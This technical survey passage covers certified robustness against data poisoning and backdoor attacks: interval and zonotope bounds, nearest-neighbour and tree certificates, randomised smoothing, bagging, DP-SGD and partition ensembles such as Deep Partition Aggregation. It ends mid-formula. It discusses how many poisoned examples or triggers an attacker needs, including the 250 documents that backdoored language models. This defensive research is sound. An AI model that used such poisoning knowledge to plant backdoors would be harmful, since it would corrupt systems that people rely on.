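*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the label certificate much faster to compute. Under certain conditions it takes only polynomial time, which is fast enough for CIFAR-10. The paper also extends the certificate to networks trained with a regression loss. With squared error, the score of a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. This makes the worst label flips easy to find by sorting the training examples by their contribution to the score. If six examples contribute 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 to a score of 1.0, flipping the largest contribution lowers the score to 0.4, and flipping the two largest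 lowers it to −0.2. The predicted label is therefore stable under one flip but not two, and no search through all pairs is needed.

Gosch and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, say that this speed reduces accuracy on clean data and that the guarantee still covers only networks of infinite width.

### Sets that training never leaves

For linear models, one can also look for a set S of weight vectors that training can't leave. If one gradient step on any allowed dataset takes every vector in S to a vector in S, then training that starts in S and converges also ends in S. When the loss is convex and has a single optimum, the end point doesn't depend on the starting point, so S contains the optimum for every allowed dataset.

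In the three-feature model no box has this property, because an exact step turns a box of radius r into one of radius 1.06r + 0.1η. A zonotope can do better. It describes each weight by a central value plus multiples of unknown numbers between −1 and 1, and several weights can share the same unknowns. If the errors in c₁, c₂ and c₃ are ηe₁, ηe₂ and ηe₃, the zonotope

θ₁ = (central value) + η · (3.46e₁ − 1.54e₂ − 1.54e₃),

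with matching expressions for θ₂ and θ₃, is a fixed point, meaning that another gradient step returns exactly the same expressions. It gives the correct range of 6.5η because it records that an error which raises one weight lowers the other two.

*Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) uses zonotopes for linear models whose training data are uncertain. The aim is to find a range for each test input that contains the predictions of every model the possible datasets could produce. The test input can be uncertain too.

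The example is exact because only the labels are uncertain, so each step is linear in the unknowns. If the features are uncertain too, each step multiplies unknowns by each other. A zonotope can't represent such products exactly, so the calculation has to replace them with new, independent unknowns. This adds slack at every step, and a fixed point exists only if training shrinks the set faster than the slack enlarges it. In the three-feature model, the slowest direction shrinks by only 2% a step, so even a small amount of slack could prevent a fixed point.

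Sometimes no method can give a finite range for the optimal weights. If the average squares and correlations of the three features could each be off by about 0.075, some allowed values would leave a combination of weights undetermined, and the optimum could be arbitrarily far away. A penalty on large weights prevents this by keeping the optimum unique, though it also changes the model.

### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

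A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the dataset and labels a test input by a majority vote of the k closest training examples, so it has no training path.

Suppose k = 7, and six of the nearest neighbours have label A and one has label B. Replacing one training example changes at most one of the seven neighbours, so n replacements leave at least 6 − n votes for A and at most 1 + n for B. With two replacements, A still wins by at least 4 to 3, but with three it can lose by 3 to 4. The label is therefore certified against two replacements and, by the same count, against two label flips.

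If the attacker can only remove examples, the next-nearest neighbours move up, and their labels are known. Suppose the eighth to thirteenth neighbours have the labels A, A, B, A, B, B. The attacker needs four B's among the seven nearest, so at most three A's can be closer than the fourth B. Nine are closer now, six from the original seven neighbours and three from the next six. The attacker therefore has to remove six A's, and the label is certified against the removal of any five examples.

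These certificates take little compute and don't depend on a random seed. But if the attacker can replace training examples, a unanimous vote among k neighbours tolerates only (k − 1)/2 replacements for odd k, so surviving 250 replacements takes at least 501 neighbours. Many of those neighbours may have little in common with the test input. The guarantee also holds only if poison can't affect k or the way distances are measured. If a neural network trained on the same data computes the features, the attacker can change every example's features at once, and the vote margin no longer guarantees the prediction.

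A decision tree's training procedure is short. At each node, the learner compares the possible yes-or-no questions by how well they separate the labels and keeps the best one. This choice depends only on counts of examples, and the test input follows only one path through the finished tree. The tool by Drews and colleagues exploits this by treating "these examples, with up to n missing" as a single object and running the learner on it. This let it cover 10⁴³² trees without building them.

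Suppose the best question at the root sends the test input to a group with seven A's and two B's. If up to two examples are missing, A still wins by at least 5 to 2. But the missing examples might also make another question look best. If that question leads to a group with six A's and three B's, A wins by at least 4 to 3, so the label is certified for n = 2. With three examples missing, the second group could be tied at 3 to 3. The method therefore has to follow every question that could look best. It works less well if many questions are almost equally good, or if deep trees end in groups of only a few examples.

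### An attacker who reacts to the model

Some models never finish training. A system that learns from user feedback may update its weights with every new response, and an attacker can watch the model and adapt. Watching gives the attacker no advantage against the certificates in the earlier sections, because they already allow for an attacker who can calculate every intermediate model in advance. Watching does matter when the clean data arrive at random over time.

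*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives one data point at each step. With probability p, an attacker who knows the entire history chooses the point from an allowed set. Otherwise, the point comes from the clean distribution. The weights keep changing, but in the long run they follow a stationary distribution, which stays the same from one step to the next. Since there is no final set of weights to certify, the certificate bounds the attacker's average success under this distribution.

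Let ℓ(θ) measure the attacker's success at weights θ, and let θ′ be the weights after the next step. For any function λ of the weights, the long-run average of ℓ is at most the highest value, over all θ and all allowed poison, of

E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ),

where E is the average over the random data point. In the stationary state, λ(θ′) and λ(θ) have the same average and cancel, which leaves the average of ℓ. An average can't exceed the highest value, so the bound holds for every strategy. The work lies in finding a λ that makes the bound tight.

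One example is a learner that estimates a mean with the update θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αz. The clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker can set 5% of the points to any values between −10 and 10. Setting λ(θ) = θ/α bounds the average of θ, because the terms in θ cancel and leave the average data point, which is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. An attacker who always sends 10 reaches this bound, so it is tight and an adaptive attacker can do no better.

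An attacker who wants a high squared error can benefit from adapting, because the best direction to push depends on whether the estimate is above or below zero. With α = 0.1, the average squared error is about 0.05 without poison and 0.55 if the attacker always sends 10. Choosing λ(θ) = 7.3θ² proves that no strategy can raise the average above about 0.71.

Bose and colleagues also use the certificate to choose the learner's settings, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights or the amount of added noise. In the example, a penalty that halves the estimate also halves how far the attacker can shift it, from 0.5 to 0.25. But it would turn a true mean of 4 into an estimate of 2, even without poison. They therefore choose settings that minimise the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified bound. They average this sum over simulated data distributions because the real distribution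 is usually unknown in advance.

The bounds are efficient to compute for mean estimation and for linear classifiers with two classes. In principle the theorem applies to any update rule, but applying it to a neural network would require maximising the expression over all possible weights. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so an attacker can still temporarily make the model much worse than the bound.

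## Randomised smoothing over training sets

Most of the certificates so far rely on an analysis of training, either of its steps or of the point where it ends. Randomised smoothing instead needs only a function that can be run many times on noisy inputs. At inference time, that function is the trained model. "Train on D, then predict at x" is also such a function, with the whole training set as its input. To smooth it, one adds random noise to D, trains a model on the noisy copy, classifies x with that model, and repeats with fresh noise. The smoothed learner returns the label that most of the models give.

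### Gaussian noise on every training input

Suppose D has N examples. Written one after another, their features form one long list of numbers. Each run adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the list. The argument from inference time then applies unchanged, with r as the distance by which an attack moves the whole list. With two classes, the label can't change as long as

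r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where p_A is the probability that a model trained on a noisy copy gives x the top label. If the attacker moves example i by a distance δᵢ, the list moves by the combined length of all the changes:

r = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The attacker may change one example by that amount, each of 100 examples by about 0.116, or each of the 60,000 MNIST images by less than 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so the radius covers one such change in the entire training set but not two.

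The proof doesn't depend on the network's size or require a convex loss. Each run can include a hyperparameter search, as long as the search uses only that run's noisy data. Each run can also use a new random seed, so the guarantee isn't tied to one seed, unlike the guarantees from methods that follow training step by step. But the guarantee applies to the vote among models trained on noisy data, and that vote may be less accurate than an ordinary model.

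### The price in training runs

As at inference time, one can only estimate p_A from the votes. If p_A were below 0.99, the chance of v unanimous votes would be below 0.99ᵛ, which first drops below 0.1% at v = 688. Establishing p_A ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence therefore takes at least 688 agreeing votes, and more if any vote disagrees. Here, 688 votes require 688 complete training runs, compared with 688 forward passes at inference time.

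The developer can use the same models for other test inputs. Training new models for each of 10,000 inputs would take almost 7 million runs. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) divides the permitted error probability evenly among the test inputs, which keeps the chance of even one wrong certificate below 0.1%. With 10,000 inputs and two classes, each input gets an error probability of one in 10 million, which raises the number of agreeing votes required from 688 to 1,604.

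### Early methods: flips and noise on the full dataset

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses random label flips as the noise. Suppose there are two classes and each run flips every label with probability 10%. Each label the attacker flips can make a given noisy dataset up to 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely. If 99% of the models give the right label, one flip can raise the share of wrong votes from 1% to at most 9%, but two flips can raise it to 81%, so the certificate covers one flip. If each run flips 30% of the labels, the factor is only 7/3 and a 99% vote covers seven flips, but the models then have to learn from data in which almost a third of the labels are wrong.

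For linear regression, there is no need to train the models. A test input's score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can bound how often random label flips change the score's sign. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula as efficient but loose.

Also in 2020, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, by Wang, Cao and colleagues, applied random flips to features. The method also flips values in the test input, so it covers triggers. According to Lorenz and colleagues, with 100 black-and-white digits from two MNIST classes, the certificate allowed two changed pixels in total across the training images and the test image.

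Such a small budget does not protect against an attacker who replaces whole examples. An MNIST image and its label have 785 values, so replacing one example can require 785 flips, but a 99% vote certifies against only seven. When Jia and colleagues ran this method on MNIST 1/7 with a flip probability of 30%, its certified accuracy was zero with 50 poisoned examples.

Weber, Xu and colleagues' *RAB* (2023) adds Gaussian noise to all the training inputs and to the test input. The attacker's budget is then the combined length (L2 norm) of the changes to the training data and the trigger. This works for a few small changes, but the required noise grows with the square root of the number of poisoned examples. In the version of MNIST 1/7 with 13,007 training images, 2% of the data is 260 images. If the attacker changes each of them by a length of 1, the combined length is about 16. Covering this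 with a 99% vote would take noise with a standard deviation of about 7, on pixel values between 0 and 1, and the models could hardly learn anything from such noisy images.

### Random subsets

Jia and colleagues showed that the random sampling in bagging is enough for a certificate, without added noise. They train each model on k examples drawn with replacement, where k is small compared with the size of the dataset.

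Suppose 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images are poisoned and each model gets 100 draws. A model's draws miss all the poisoned images with probability (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.85. The attacker can therefore influence at most about 15% of the models. In the worst case, all of these models would have voted for the top label and now vote for the runner-up. The label is safe if the top label's lead is more than twice the affected share, which is about 31 percentage points. In general, for a budget of n replacements in the whole dataset, the condition is

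p_A − p_B > 2 · (1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ).

If the attacker can only delete examples, a lead of about 15 points is enough. The affected subsets can no longer occur, so the top label loses their votes but the runner-up doesn't gain them.

The poisoned examples can be arbitrary, because the calculation depends only on whether a subset contains any of them. The number of replacements covered also grows with the dataset, doubling if N doubles while k and the lead stay the same. With random flips, by contrast, a 99% vote covers seven flipped labels regardless of the dataset's size.

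In 2020, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST with 100 poisoned examples, using 1,000 models and k = 100. On MNIST 1/7, with k = 50 and 50 poisoned examples, they reached 96.95%. Both results needed little computation. Training 1,000 models on 100 examples each means processing 100,000 examples per pass, fewer than in two ordinary passes through MNIST.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model sees only a tiny part of the data. Larger subsets give better models but are more likely to contain poison. For the harder CIFAR-10 task, Jia and colleagues used subsets of k = 500 examples by default. At that size, even a unanimous vote among 1,000 models certifies a prediction against only about 65 poisoned examples. They got better results with k = 100 by using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but this assumes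 that nobody poisoned the pretraining.

The same arithmetic is discouraging for large training sets. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant their backdoor. Even with a unanimous vote and unlimited models, bagging can certify against 250 arbitrary replacements only if fewer than half of the subsets contain a replaced document. Each model could then train on at most about 1/360 of the data.

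Jia and colleagues proved that no larger budget can be certified without assumptions about the learner, because some learner might change its answer whenever its subset contains a poisoned example. A real learner usually tolerates a few bad examples, so bagging is probably more robust than its certificate shows.

In *BagFlip* (2022), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni combined random subsets with random flips. If the attacker can change only a few features of each poisoned example, the flips may hide the change, so a subset that contains poisoned examples can still count towards the certificate. But BagFlip treats the label as one more feature, so, as Rose and Oprea point out, it can cover changed labels only if features and labels have the same number of possible values. With black-and-white pixels, it can't cover changed labels on MNIST, which has ten classes.

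### Noise inside training

Another approach adds noise during training instead of to the data. DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, draws a random batch at each step, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The final weights are therefore random, and differential privacy limits how far their distribution can shift when someone changes the data. This privacy guarantee provides the poisoning certificate, unlike in private prediction, where a poisoning certificate was used to reduce the noise needed for privacy.

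Ma, Zhu and Hsu made this connection in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). Under the simplest form of differential privacy, changing n examples multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(n·ε_priv). This bound soon becomes useless as n grows. With ε_priv = 0.3 and 50 changed examples, the factor is about 3 million. Jia and colleagues tested the method with nearly these settings (their version of privacy also allowed a tiny additive term) and again found a certified accuracy of zero.

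A much tighter analysis appeared in May 2026, by Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. It starts from the usual definition of differential privacy, which has two parameters: the probability of any event with the original data is at most exp(ε_priv) times its probability with the changed data, plus δ. Take the event that the model gives x the label A, and let p_A′ be its probability after the attack. Rearranging the definition gives

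p_A′ ≥ exp(−ε_priv) · (p_A − δ).

A training algorithm satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε_priv and δ, because a larger ε_priv allows a smaller δ. The privacy profile gives the smallest possible δ for every ε_priv. Earlier certificates mostly used a single pair or a coarser summary, while Saxena and colleagues use the whole profile to find the best lower bound on the probability of A after the attack. They bound the probability of "any label except B" in the same way. If the two lower bounds add up to more than 1, A still beats B after the attack.

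The DP-SGD certificate covers an attacker who adds or removes up to R examples. When the noise is heavy, a simple approximation gives a rough value for R. Let γ be the average batch's share of the dataset, and σ the noise's standard deviation divided by the maximum gradient length. Changing R examples shifts a step by about Rγ/σ standard deviations of its noise, and over T steps the total shift is √T times as large. Suppose γ = 1/400, σ = 5 and training takes eight passes, or 3,200 steps. With two classes, a 99% vote covers about 82 added or removed examples. After 16 passes, it would cover about 58.

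Saxena and colleagues also found a mistake in an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, from *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023). That analysis does not account for how several changed examples can shift a gradient sum further than one can. Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version for comparison and report that their own method certifies more on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Privacy researchers already have software for combining the profiles of several noisy steps. Saxena and colleagues use it to combine noise during training with Gaussian noise on the test input, which gives a certificate against backdoors. The main computational burden is again the number of models, each of which now trains on the full dataset. The calculation must also check R + 1 cases, one for each split of the R changes into additions and removals.

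### A common framework for subsets and noise

In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a framework that includes most of the methods above as special cases. For each model, it draws a random subset, adds noise to the features and labels of the drawn examples, trains on the result, and classifies a noisy copy of the test input. Leaving out some of these steps gives the older methods:

| Method | Training examples | Noise on features | Noise on labels |
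|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | All | None | Flips |
| RAB | All | Gaussian | None |
| Bagging | Random subset | None | None |
| BagFlip | Random subset | Flips | Flips |

The new framework sets four separate limits on the attacker: the number of poisoned examples in the whole dataset, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The attacker can replace examples but can't insert or delete them, whereas Jia and colleagues' certificate for plain bagging covers insertions and deletions too.

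There are about 10⁴⁷⁸ ways to make 100 draws from 60,000 examples, and each gives its own distribution of noisy datasets. Rose and Oprea compare each sequence of draws from the clean data with the same sequence from the poisoned data. If s of the drawn examples are poisoned and the attacker can move each by a distance of at most ε, the centres of the two distributions are at most ε√s apart. This bound depends only on s, so the calculation needs just 101 cases, one for each s from 0 to 100, and the binomial distribution gives their probabilities.

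For two Gaussian clouds a distance r apart, the probability of any event differs by at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. Averaging this over the 101 cases gives the largest possible shift in any label's share of the vote. With 60,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, 100 draws per model and σ = 0.5, the results are:

| Largest change to each poisoned image | Largest shift in a label's vote share | Lead needed for a certificate |
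|---|---|---|
| Length 0.5 | 6.1 points | 12.1 points |
| Length 1 | 10.7 points | 21.4 points |
| Length 2 | 14.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Any length | 15.4 points | 30.7 points |

The last row is plain bagging. Noise helps considerably if the attacker can only make small changes. In Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST, with the same σ and the same number of draws, their certificates covered substantially more poisoned examples than those from bagging at length 1, but nearly the same number at length 2.

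The full method improves on this simple calculation by using f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. The most useful are the hockey-stick divergences. For each factor β, they measure how far the probability of an event under one distribution can exceed β times its probability under the other. They contain the same information as the privacy profile. Knowing them exactly for every β gives the strongest certificate possible for anyone who knows only p_A and p_B. Rose and Oprea work out these divergences separately for each kind of noise and show how to combine them, so a new combination of noise types doesn't need a new proof.

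Comparing matching draws can overstate the attacker's power, because the bound also holds for a learner that knows which examples it received. In plain bagging this usually makes no difference, since the examples are unaltered and the learner can recognise them. The framework therefore gives exactly the certificate that Jia and colleagues derived for replacements. With noise, the learner can't always tell which examples it received, so the vote may be more robust than the certificate shows. The framework also exactly reproduces BagFlip's certificate, which has the same slack.

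### What the combination gains

The largest gains are against backdoors. On MNIST 1/7, Rose and Oprea let the attacker move each poisoned image and the test image by a length of 1. RAB gave no useful certificates once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, while the new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% (260 images) poisoned. With 100 draws, a model receives about two of these images on average, so the typical combined length, including the trigger, is √3 instead of 16. With a 99% vote, noise of about 0.75 is then enough, which is one of the two levels Rose and Oprea used.

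Adding noise to the labels is riskier, because only the labels specify what the model should learn. Rose and Oprea kept each label with 90% probability and found improvements over plain bagging only on two-class tasks. On MNIST 1/7, they certified some predictions against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training data. With ten classes, the damage to the models outweighed the benefit.

They also compared kinds of feature noise on MNIST, with equal standard deviations. Gaussian noise worked best when the attacker had a limit on the Euclidean length of each change (L2) or on the largest change to any pixel (L∞). When the limit was on the sum of the absolute pixel changes (L1), Laplace noise was slightly better than Gaussian noise with 1.5% or more of the data poisoned. Uniform noise was competitive only under the L1 limit, with up to about 1.2% poisoned.

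These experiments used 10,000 models for the MNIST tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The networks were small, and in the experiments with subsets, each trained on 25 to 1,000 examples. Plain bagging is still better if the attacker can make large changes, because the noise then only makes the models worse. Rose and Oprea say they don't yet understand well how to balance smaller subsets against more noise. Their certificates also don't use the learner's properties, such as a tendency to change little when its data change little.

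### Why FullCert and BagFlip are hard to compare

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that their interval method, FullCert, cannot be compared directly with BagFlip. They plotted each method's certified accuracy against its own kind of attack. The attacker could slightly shift every feature of every example for FullCert, and flip one feature or label in a certain share of the MNIST 1/7 images for BagFlip.

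Neither certificate protects much against the attack that the other covers. A shift of 0.0001 in every pixel changes all 784 features of every training image, which is far too many for a method that counts changed features. Turning one pixel from black to white is a shift of 1, which is 10,000 times the ε that FullCert used on these images. A higher certified accuracy therefore doesn't make one method better than the other.

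BagFlip trains 1,000 models and certifies their vote, whereas FullCert certifies a single model from an ordinary training run. BagFlip's certificate has a small chance of being wrong, while FullCert's guarantee is deterministic. BagFlip also requires features with a limited number of possible values.

Gaussian noise allows a fairer comparison with FullCert because, as Rose and Oprea note, a limit on the change to each feature can be converted into a limit on the total length of the change. Shifting all 784 pixels of FullCert's 9,831 training images by 0.0001 gives a total length of about 0.28. If the learner also adds noise to the test image, shifting that image too adds almost nothing to this length. With σ = 0.5, a prediction is certified against this attack if it wins just over 71% of the vote. FullCert reached a certified accuracy of 60% on this task when training from random weights.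 Ones and sevens are easy to tell apart even in noisy images, so smoothing would probably certify more of the test images than FullCert does. But it would need many training runs, and its certificate would not apply to the single model that FullCert analyses.

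## Splitting the training data among many models

Bagging draws its subsets at random, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Dividing the training set into fixed parts that don't overlap removes this problem, because each example is then used to train exactly one model.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts using a hash function, which turns each example into a whole number. It trains one model on each part, and the k models vote on every test input.

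### The vote-margin certificate

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The certified number of insertions and deletions is therefore half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c. The labels are numbered, and a tie goes to the lower number. The prediction then survives up to

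ρ = ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋

insertions or deletions. The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival label c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose k = 50, the leader has 34 votes, the runner-up has 10, and the other six go to other labels. With 12 changes, the attacker can force a tie at 22 to 22. The certificate therefore covers 12 insertions or deletions if ties favour the leader, but only 11 if they favour the runner-up.

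The hash must depend only on the example itself. If examples were instead assigned to parts in turn, deleting the first would move all the others to a different part and could change every vote. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by k. An attacker who knows the hash can choose which model each poisoned example reaches, but the certificate holds even for the worst choice.

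Replacing an example can count as two changes, because it is a deletion followed by an insertion. The new image usually has a different pixel sum, so one part loses an example and another gains one. Two votes can then change, so a certificate for 12 insertions or deletions covers only six replacements. A label flip doesn't change the pixel sum, so with this hash it affects only one vote.

### What the proof needs and what the ensemble costs

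The proof doesn't rely on gradients, losses or weights, so the members can be neural networks, decision trees or anything else that learns from examples. It holds however much a poisoned member changes.

The proof requires that training on an unchanged part always gives the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part before training and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the models' errors less alike. Because training is deterministic, the guarantee is too, and the same models can certify any number of test inputs without the risk of error growing.

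The developer has to store k models and run all of them for each prediction. Training need not take much more computation than for a single model, since each example still appears only once per pass. The more serious drawback is that each model is trained on only about 1/k of the data, so splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates but makes each model less accurate.

If the training data is split among k models, even a unanimous vote can't be certified against more than k/2 changes. Certifying against the 250 inserted documents that were enough to backdoor language models would take at least 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text.

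### From deleting pixels to deleting examples

The method grew out of randomised ablation, a defence for fixed models that Levine and Feizi had developed against attackers who alter a few pixels. Randomised ablation deletes most of an image's pixels at random, classifies the rest, and repeats this many times to get a vote. The deleted pixels are marked as missing, so the model receives only pixels that come from the input, whereas with random flips it can't distinguish real pixels from changed ones. On ImageNet, the median certificate covered 16 altered pixels, compared with one for a method based on flips.

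At training time, examples take the place of pixels, and each model trains on only a few of them. Doing this with independent random subsets is close to bagging. Levine and Feizi calculated how much more exposed the models are to flipped labels when the data is split into fixed parts instead. With 200 of 60,000 labels flipped and 50 labels per model, a random subset has a 15.4% chance of containing a flipped label. With fixed parts, the flips can affect at most 200 of the 1,200 models, or 16.7%. The difference is small because two flipped labels rarely land in the same small subset.

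The fixed parts also avoid sampling error. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares published results on CIFAR-10. With 10 poisoned examples, fixed parts gave a certified accuracy of more than 46%, and random subsets gave less than 40%. With 20, the figures were about 34% and less than 25%. The two certificates cover slightly different attacks, but both include insertions.

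### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi's results from 2020 show how the trade-off depends on the task:

| Task | Parts | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived by half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
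| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model is trained on about 20 images and misclassifies half of the test digits. The vote is still 93.4% accurate because the wrong votes are spread over several digits. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from so few images. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack, so fewer than half could be certified against an attack of any size.

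### Sharing features between the members

If the attacker can only flip labels, the images are trustworthy and all members can use them. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi trained one network on all the images, without labels, to extract useful features. Each member then fitted a linear classifier to the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, the average member was 75.8% accurate instead of 23.2%, and the vote was 89.0% accurate. Half of the test images were certified against 392 label flips, compared with 175 for the random-flip method of Rosenfeld and colleagues. On MNIST, the corresponding figure was 645 flips with 3,000 members. Abstract Gradient Training could not beat an ensemble of that size on label flips.

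In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each member a single label for the task of telling ones from sevens. An algorithm first sorted all the images into two clusters without using labels, so the labels were needed only to identify which cluster contained the ones. This classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction would stay correct even if 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (45.8%) were flipped.

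As with nearest neighbours, the vote margin guarantees nothing if an attacker can alter the images that the shared network learns from. Using features from a network pretrained on other data avoids this problem only if that data is clean.

### Getting more out of the votes

Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, trains models on overlapping parts of the data. It splits the data into k·d small buckets and uses each bucket to train d of k·d models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, but a poisoned example now reaches d models instead of one, and the developer knows which ones.

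This helps because some of those d models may already vote for the runner-up, and poisoning them can't reduce the lead. A poisoned bucket can cut the lead by two for each of its models that votes for the leader and by one for each that votes for a third label. The certificate assumes the attacker picks the buckets with the largest total reductions.

Suppose k = 50 and d = 4, so there are 200 models. The leader has 120 votes and the runner-up has 72, a lead of 48, and ties go to the leader. If a poisoned bucket could turn four of the leader's votes into votes for the runner-up, it would cut the lead by eight, and the certificate would cover six changes. But if at least one of the four models trained on each bucket already votes for the runner-up, a poisoned bucket can cut the lead by at most six, and the certificate covers eight changes.

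Training takes d times as long because there are d times as many models. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, 32 times the training raised certified accuracy only from 46.4% to 50.3% with 10 changes, and from 19.4% to 19.9% with 20. Wang and colleagues also calculated how far a single insertion or deletion could lower accuracy over the whole test set. The resulting collective certificates were less than one percentage point higher than those from certifying each input separately.

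*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes an improvement that takes less computation. In an ordinary vote, members that choose neither of the two top labels don't affect the gap between them. The paper's method adds a second round, in which every member votes for whichever of the two it gives the higher score. In the example with 34 votes against 10, if five of the other six members prefer the leader, the second round ends 39 to 11 and the certificate covers 14 changes instead of 12. This assumes that the attacker can't succeed with fewer changes in some other way, such as by getting a different rival into the second round, so the full calculation has to check those possibilities too.

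The second round needs no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, it certified more predictions than Finite Aggregation with d = 32 when the attacker could make 15 or more changes. When the attacker can make only a few changes, it can be slightly worse, because it relies on scores from members that may be unreliable for that input.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, but this figure should be treated with caution. It comes from a version in which each member is an average of 32 networks, trained on the same part of the data with different seeds. On CIFAR-10 with 20 changes, this version had a certified accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 27.5% when each member averaged 16 networks. Doubling the number of networks should not make such a difference, and on a set of German traffic signs it added less than half a point. The gains in the rest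 of the comparison are much smaller.

### Budgets in months instead of examples

The proof counts affected parts rather than poisoned examples, so changing the hash can change what the budget measures. Suppose each part contains the data from one calendar month. An attacker who is active during three months can affect at most three models, however many examples they insert, so a lead of six votes guarantees the prediction if ties favour the leader. The dates must be reliable, since an attacker who can backdate examples can affect every part. Lorenz and colleagues cite a paper by Wang and Feizi on this kind of robustness, *Temporal robustness against data poisoning* (2023).

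### How close this is to the best possible

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all learners, not just ensembles. Suppose even the best learner needs n clean examples to classify a certain test input correctly. The conjecture is that with N training examples, the largest number of poisoned examples any learner can tolerate is N/n, up to a constant factor.

Suppose that, in a memorisation task, one in every 1,000 training images shows a rare bird, and a learner can name the bird only if it has seen a labelled picture of it. The learner then needs about 1,000 images, so n is about 1,000. A training set of 50,000 images contains about 50 pictures of the bird. If an attacker adds 50 more pictures of the bird, all labelled with the same wrong name, the evidence for the two names is equal, and no learner can do better than guess between them.

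If the clean data is split into 50 parts of 1,000 images, about 32 of the parts contain at least one picture of the bird. Even if the other 18 models all vote for the same wrong name, the correct name wins 32 to 18, and the certificate covers seven insertions. Both 7 and 50 are constant multiples of N/n, so the ensemble is already optimal in the conjecture's terms.

The conjecture has been proved only for two idealised tasks, one of which is a form of memorisation. If it holds in general, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that their members use the most data-efficient learner. A factor of seven still matters in practice, and better vote counting can recover some of it, but larger gains would have to come from members that learn from fewer examples. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this: shared features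 helped far more than overlapping parts did, although against a weaker attacker.

The conjecture concerns attacks on one chosen test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the power of attacks on a model's overall accuracy, where the attacker must use the same poisoned dataset for all test inputs.

### Adding an inference-time certifier

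The vote-margin certificate already gives some protection against backdoors. Suppose a car's camera records a traffic cone that may be a trigger, and the ensemble's members vote on the picture. If the winning answer leads by enough votes, an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the same answer for that picture. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, this stops the backdoor as long as the trigger doesn't also fool the clean-data ensemble.

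*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) covers that case too. For each test input, it runs an inference-time certifier on every member to check whether any allowed trigger could change that member's vote, and it counts members without a certificate as abstaining. Each member has fixed weights, so an ordinary certifier is enough, and PECAN avoids the products of uncertain weights and uncertain activations that cause problems for the interval methods. Any progress in verifying fixed networks also directly improves PECAN.

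An abstention counts against the leader, because a trigger might turn that member's vote without any poisoning. If N₁ members have certified votes for the leader, N₂ have certified votes for the runner-up and N₃ abstain, the certificate covers

⌊ ( N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t ) / 2 ⌋

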